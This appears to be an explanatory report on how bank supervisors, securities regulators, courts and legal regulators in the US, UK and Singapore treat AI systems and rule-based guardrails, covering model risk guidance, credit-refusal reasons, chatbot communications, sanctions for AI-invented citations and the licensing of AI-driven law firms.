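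| Debt limit that analysts derived from past defaults | Arguably | Statistics underpin its design |
| Statistical credit score that a rule compares with a cutoff | Yes | It is a statistical estimate |
| Trained classifier that scores answers for risk | Probably | It is non-generative AI that produces an estimate |
| Language model that judges answers | No | It is generative AI |

These answers follow from the guidance's wording, and an examiner could disagree about the debt limit or the classifier. According to the last two rows, a bank that replaces its classifier with a language model takes that check outside the guidance, even though the language model may be harder to validate.

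### The duties that remain

Systems that SR 26-2 does not cover still need controls. Under the footnote that excludes generative AI, a bank's own risk management should determine those controls. Regulators can also still act against violations of law, and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly.

SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for failing to comply. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

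The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomes the end of a framework that did not fit language models but sees a risk in removing it without a replacement. It expects examiners to keep asking questions. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the regulators had called it guidance. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that guidance will feel optional during an examination.

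Other changes may make examiners less demanding about paperwork. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks rather than process and documentation. Examiners might then focus less on a missing validation report than on a payment agent that could lose a lot of money.

Older validation practices still seem worth keeping for a language model that can affect customers. SR 26-2 recommends that banks validate products they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code and data. A bank that rents a language model likewise cannot inspect it, but the bank can test the whole system on its own cases and compare the results with what later happened.

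### The OCC's questions for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners, Bulletin 2026-54. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout. The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It sets no requirements, and banks need not assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks can still use it to prepare for examiners' questions.

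The OCC groups sixteen components under six "pillars". The right-hand column below adds examples of what a guardrail could contribute; these examples are not the OCC's.

| Pillar | Components | Possible contribution from a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Code that allows only listed actions |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Limits on the damage one action can do |
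| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Vetoes, required approvals and filters for personal data |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency (also human review) | Counts of blocked actions and staff overrides |
| Resilience | Operational resilience (also cybersecurity) | A switch that suspends the system |
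| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Proofs, test results and logs |

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes what these headings cover. For permitted use, a bank may record what an agent should and should not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must step in. A gate like LeanGuard can enforce much of that record as rules on every call. The examiner could then compare the written purpose with the running rules.

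The amount and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, and a figure such as "99% accurate" describes only the average. Records may include an inventory that links each system's limits to its owner, origin and monitoring.

Morrison Foerster reports that model risk management principles "may be instructive" for generative AI, with adjustments for systems whose answers vary or that vendors update continually. An OCC examiner may well ask about validation, then, even though the regulators took generative AI out of their model guidance seven months earlier.

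### Why a simple program can be the greater risk

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

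This makes sense because a mistake in fixed code repeats itself. Suppose a program moves money from savings whenever a customer's current account falls below $500, and a programmer types 5,000 by mistake. The program will make an unwanted transfer for every customer whose balance is between $500 and $5,000, perhaps all in one night. By contrast, a language model that gets one internal memo in twenty wrong does no harm until somebody relies on a wrong memo.

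Calling a system "deterministic" is therefore unlikely to put it in a lower tier. Morrison Foerster lists factors for classifying a use, including its consequences, financial impact, autonomy and permissions, whether its actions are reversible, and how explainable it is. Determinism is not listed, but fixed code can improve several of the factors that are.

A bank might let an agent make payments of up to $200, only to payees the customer has used before, and no more than 1,000 times a day across all customers. The agent can pay out at most $200,000 a day, whatever the language model does. This is a formal guarantee, assuming that every payment passes through the code that enforces these limits and that the list of payees is right. It does not show that a customer wanted any particular payment. An examiner who asks about consequences will probably find the daily limit more useful than a proof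 that the code always gives the same result.

### Human review at a bank's speed

The OCC's framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster notes that a human on the loop needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority.

The Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have both expressed doubts about relying on human review. One difficulty is volume. If an agent proposes 5,000 payments a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take almost 42 hours a day, and 30 seconds may be too short to notice a plausible mistake. Limited understanding of the AI also makes review difficult. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of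 firms said they only partially understood the AI they used.

Fixed code can make a reviewer's job more manageable by choosing which cases the reviewer sees. If only payments to new payees need approval, and these are 2% of 5,000 payments, the reviewer has 100 to check and can spend four minutes on each. The code guarantees that no payment to a new payee goes out without approval. The reviewer's catch rate still has to be measured, for instance by planting errors, and the other 4,900 payments depend on the remaining controls.

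### The state examiners' playbook

State regulators acted before the OCC. In September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The materials also cover generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small.

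A list of documents may be more practical for a small bank than general principles. The bank can start with the specification, the test results, the known exceptions and the name of whoever checked the assumptions, since it would need these for any claim about a guardrail.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Some legal duties apply whatever technology a firm uses. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

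The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how the duty to give specific reasons applies to lenders that use AI. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by arguing that its algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot simply pick the nearest reason from a sample form if that is not the real reason. The CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the regulation and does not depend on any circular.

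A rule layer can supply strong evidence of why a loan was refused. If fixed code refused the applicant whose debts were 45% of income, it can log the rule the applicant failed, the version of that rule and the figures it used. The system can then give the reason in a prewritten sentence that no language model rewrites. The log proves that this rule led to the refusal, provided no other part of the system could also refuse the loan.

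It does not prove that the income figure was right or that the rule is lawful, since an exact rule can still discriminate. If several rules failed, someone also has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. A rule that uses a credit score also requires reasons for the score.

The evidence is much weaker if a language model makes the decision and then explains it, because the explanation may not match what drove the decision. Constrained decoding can make this worse, because a schema that lacks the real reason forces the model to output a false one. The 2023 circular describes this error. An "other" option that sends the case to a loan officer would avoid that error, but it would not show that the reasons the model selects are true.

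### What a broker's chatbot tells customers

Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, must follow rules on what they write as well as what they do. Their US self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), said in a 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm is responsible for a chatbot's messages whether it built or bought the chatbot.

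FINRA requires communications to be fair and balanced, and it bans false, exaggerated and promissory claims. If a firm sends a written message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a qualified supervisor, called a principal, must usually approve it first. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm can review according to risk. How the rules treat a chatbot's messages depends on what it sends and to how many people, which is hard to apply when the chatbot words the same advice differently for each customer.

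The simplest solution for standard questions is to have a principal approve a list of replies and have code block everything else. This guarantees that each message matches an approved text, but not that it suits the customer's question, as the Tessa case showed.

No exact check exists for "fair and balanced", so a firm needs to measure how often its chatbot's free-text replies violate that standard. Even if a supervisor reads 300 randomly chosen replies and finds no violations, a chatbot that sends 100,000 replies a month could still be sending almost 1,000 that violate it.

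Evidence that falls short of proof can still count, because FINRA's supervision rule requires only a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. A firm that knows its filter's miss rate and reviews more messages where the filter is weak has a better argument that it meets this standard than one that relies on the vendor's claim. The same rule would apply to a system that checks trades before they go through, such as the Lean-Agent Protocol. The firm would need evidence that its policies were translated accurately into formal rules, as well as the proofs.

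Fixed code is better suited to record-keeping. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires broker-dealers to keep their business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Code can hold each message until the archive confirms that it has stored a copy. If all messages go through that code, none can be sent without being recorded.

In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA also suggested that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used. These logs show what the customer received, which rerunning the request may not reproduce, but they do not show whether it was accurate. In 2025, FINRA began reviewing its rules, including those on communications and records, so firms should check the current text.

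### Britain and Singapore

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines models more broadly than US bank supervisors do. Since May 2024, its model risk principles have applied to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. The PRA's definition includes models with qualitative outputs, which could cover a language model's text. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex rules and algorithms that are not models but strongly affect business decisions. A bank could therefore need to validate both a language model and its rule-based guardrails in the UK, even when SR 26-2 covers neither in the US.

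The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, including those that make named senior managers accountable and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also runs a programme in which firms test AI systems with its support. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

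Under the Consumer Duty, a proof about one component can support a firm's case but is not enough on its own. A firm can use code to prove that its chatbot never offers a loan to someone outside the eligibility rules. It needs surveys, complaints and repayment records to assess whether customers understood the loan and whether it left them worse off.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would cover all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The OCC, by contrast, plays down technical sophistication. Moving a decision from a language model into fixed code could lower a firm's reliance on AI, but the firm would still have to test the facts that the model passes to the code. Firms in Singapore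 should check the latest version of the guidelines before designing tests around the proposal.

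## What courts and legal regulators accept

Courts and legal regulators oversee lawyers and rarely test or approve the software lawyers use. Whoever signs a court document is responsible for everything in it, whether the text came from a junior colleague or a language model. A guardrail can make a false citation less likely and may help a law firm show that it took care, but it seldom excuses a lawyer who files a false citation.

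### How much checking the duty requires

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most US states follow in some form, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty towards the court, to generative AI. It is advisory, but courts and state bars cite it. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* is likewise based on the view that AI creates no new duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work.

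Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of some contracts against the originals and found them accurate does not necessarily have to check the rest. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking if the lawyer's experience with it justifies some trust. A measured error rate can therefore count as evidence, but even if 60 randomly chosen summaries from a set of 2,000 contain no errors, nearly 100 in the set could still be wrong.

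Lawyers have to check the citations and analysis in a court filing before submitting it. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) makes part of this duty explicit. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", and courts can impose sanctions if this is untrue. The rule applies whether AI or a person made up the citation. The Supreme Court also overrode local orders that had required lawyers to disclose their use of AI, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026).

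England may adopt stricter rules for witness evidence. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), considers whether lawyers need new rules. Lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial, but would not have to disclose AI use in a document that names the lawyer responsible for it, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed no final report in December 2026.

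### Mata and Ayinde

The best-known case about invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, reports in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, both for the original error and for standing by the fake cases.

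Because the judge attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, loaded the fake decision's full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The publishers removed the text within days, but until then a program searching either database for a quotation from the fake decision could have found it.

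The leading English ruling is *Ayinde*, which the Divisional Court of the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's housing claim. She denied using AI, but the court did not accept her explanation. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the most serious cases could lead to prosecution for contempt.

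The ruling also concerned the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* quotes the court's demand for "an appropriate degree of oversight". The judges wanted managers to take practical measures and said future hearings would examine whether they had. A guardrail is probably most useful here as evidence of such measures. A managing partner can point to software that blocks unverified citations as a reasonable precaution, though the lawyer who signs the document still has to check the citations.

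### When the tool was made for lawyers

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit considered the conduct of a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to help write a brief. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the lower court to produce a first draft, and he then worked on it for six hours. The judges grew suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The sources in the citations they questioned were real, but three quotations did not appear in them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentencing decision it had actually upheld in an earlier case.

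The court gave the lawyer no credit for choosing a specialist product. It wrote that lawyers must know how a technology can go wrong even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford tests of legal research tools. The cases were real, but that did not help him either. The court removed him from the appeal, denied him payment for it and sent the matter to its chief judge for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

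The judges did not investigate how the software produced the errors, so *Farris* is not evidence of CoCounsel's error rate. It does show the limits of guaranteeing that every citation is real. A text search would have flagged all three quotations, but someone had to read the earlier case to notice that the brief had its outcome backwards.

Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm based in England, had a similar experience with a tool it was piloting, according to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen describes asking the firm what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. The firm's letter quoted an insolvency rule as giving him that power, but he looked the rule up on the government's legislation website and found nothing of the kind in it. When he asked for an explanation, the firm replied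 that the words were a "summary conclusion", not a quotation, which he found impossible to accept.

The Law Gazette reports that the firm had also used AI for the second letter. The judge concluded that a junior lawyer had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" and that a solicitor and a partner had failed to supervise properly. He intended the ruling as a public admonishment, and the firm reported itself to its regulator. A check for exact quotations would have stopped the first letter but probably not the second, which quoted a real part of the rule and gave a false account of where the invented words came from.

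### A valid argument with invented quotations

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The resulting brief contained invented quotations and false descriptions of cases, and it cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. The lawyer told the court that he had meant to check the text but had not.

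The court held that a lawyer who hands research and writing to AI accepts the risk of fictitious authority, because such errors are now foreseeable, and cannot use his failure to check as a defense. The judge accepted that the brief's legal arguments were valid but still reprimanded him publicly. The sanction would have been heavier if he had not already lost his job. He had not mentioned AI until the judge questioned him about each false statement in turn.

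The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which another appeals court decided four days earlier, and finds that the two courts agreed on the duty to verify AI's work but differed on how harshly to punish a failure. The appeals court that decided *Farris* also sanctioned two lawyers over more than 24 fake citations in another 2026 case, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

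### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor. It had listed 1,455 on 17 May, so it grew by about five cases a day, although some additions may be older cases that Charlotin had only recently found.

The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on content invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a court noticed but did not write about. Coverage also varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 and Westlaw on 797, according to the UNC Law Library.

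The count does not give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. It would rise if AI use grew, courts checked filings more carefully or judges wrote about the problem more often, even if the tools were improving. It is also a poor measure of lawyers' conduct, since about 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. These people have no professional licence to lose, so a guardrail inside a public chatbot may prevent more of their errors than the threat of discipline.

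### Garfield, a law firm built around software

Garfield.Law is an exception, because a regulator looked closely at the software before the firm could take clients. The system helps people and small businesses in England recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 by preparing letters and court documents from the invoices and contracts they upload. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced its approval in May 2025 after an eight-month process, according to the Law Gazette. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the regulator examined "the product, the people involved and the risks".

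The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* describes several safeguards:

- The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models.
- It takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- The firm has processes for checking quality, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest.
- Claims received closer oversight in the launch phase.

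Named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's outputs and anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Philip Young, one of the founders, as head of legal practice. The register lists only general licence conditions and shows that the firm may also do other work, such as probate. The bar on case law therefore does not appear to be a formal term of the licence, and a client could not find it in the register.

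Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a fixed expert system has overall control of the language model and that a lawyer checks any document the model writes before the firm issues it. He added that lawyers now rarely change anything, and that the human reviewer might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He could be right, but lawyers could also be making few changes because they miss errors. Planting known errors in some drafts would help to check this.

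By June 2026, clients had started more than 600 claims, and Garfield had recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026) reports that the firm charges £2 for a letter and £50 to file a claim, and that almost all the disputes settled before a hearing. These figures show that people use the service, but they don't show how many claims succeeded or how often a document contained a mistake.

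Garfield's first trial took place on 14 May 2026 at Wandsworth County Court in London, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). A freelance consultant was claiming £7,000 in unpaid fees from a business represented by a solicitor and a barrister. Garfield prepared her case, including four witness statements and the trial bundle, and hired a junior barrister to argue it. She paid about £400 and won the case.

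One win is weak evidence about the software, particularly since the dispute turned on an oral agreement and a person presented the case. The judge did not comment on Garfield's role. Under the Civil Justice Council's proposal, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare trial witness statements. If the rule were adopted and covered small claims, Garfield could not draft such statements as it did here.

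### LawFairy and licences elsewhere

In February 2026, the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which uses fixed rules to assess visa and citizenship applications. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reported in November that the firm had completed its first consumer case, in which a Swiss national obtained a UK visa. LawFairy's head of commercial told Thomas that a large proportion of immigration cases depend on objective criteria. The system flags the rest for a person, such as those that depend on whether an applicant is credible. A lawyer Thomas interviewed warned that the software might not recognise when a case involves an exception its rules don't cover. It would then not flag the case for a person.

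Both firms had to meet the SRA's ordinary rules, and neither is in a sandbox. Utah's Supreme Court has run a sandbox for legal services since 2020, separate from the state's scheme for prescription renewals. Arizona has licensed law firms with non-lawyer owners since 2021. Technology companies can use either route, and some Canadian provinces also have sandboxes. But Thomas found in April 2026 that no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising AI-driven firms. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox for AI systems, but testing a product there does not license it to practise law.

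### What code can enforce

Most of these duties have a part that a program can enforce exactly and a part that it cannot.

| Requirement | What code can enforce | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Citations are real and accurate | No filing until lookups and quotation searches succeed | Whether each source supports the argument |
| The system proposes no case law | No access to a case database, and only approved wording for legal points | Whether this claim needs a precedent |
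| The client approves each step | Nothing goes out without a recorded approval of that exact document | Whether the client understood it |
| Claims stay within £10,000 | Rejection of any larger amount | Whether the debt is really owed |
| Client information stays confidential | No uploads to unapproved services | Whether the client gave informed consent |
| A lawyer supervises the work | No filing without a named lawyer's sign-off | Whether the work is good enough to file |

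Garfield's ban on case law is easiest to enforce if the model can only fill gaps in prepared letters. If it writes freely, a filter can block text that looks like a citation, but the model could still state a rule from a case without naming the case. One drawback of the ban is that a client whose claim depends on a precedent needs a lawyer to find it.

Confidentiality depends on which AI service a lawyer uses as well as on what they enter. In *Munir*, a 2026 immigration ruling that Slaughter and May summarise, a tribunal warned that lawyers who upload confidential documents to open AI tools should be referred to the data protection regulator. A firm can block these tools on its own network, but not on an employee's phone.

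Sign-off is the hardest requirement to enforce with code, because a program can record that a lawyer clicked to approve a document, but not whether the lawyer read it. Shortly before the hearing in *Fivehouse*, the head of the government office involved told his staff to verify every quotation "with your eyes". Software can speed up this check by showing each cited passage beside the sentence that relies on it. It could also block sign-off until the lawyer has opened every source, but the lawyer could still open the sources without reading them.
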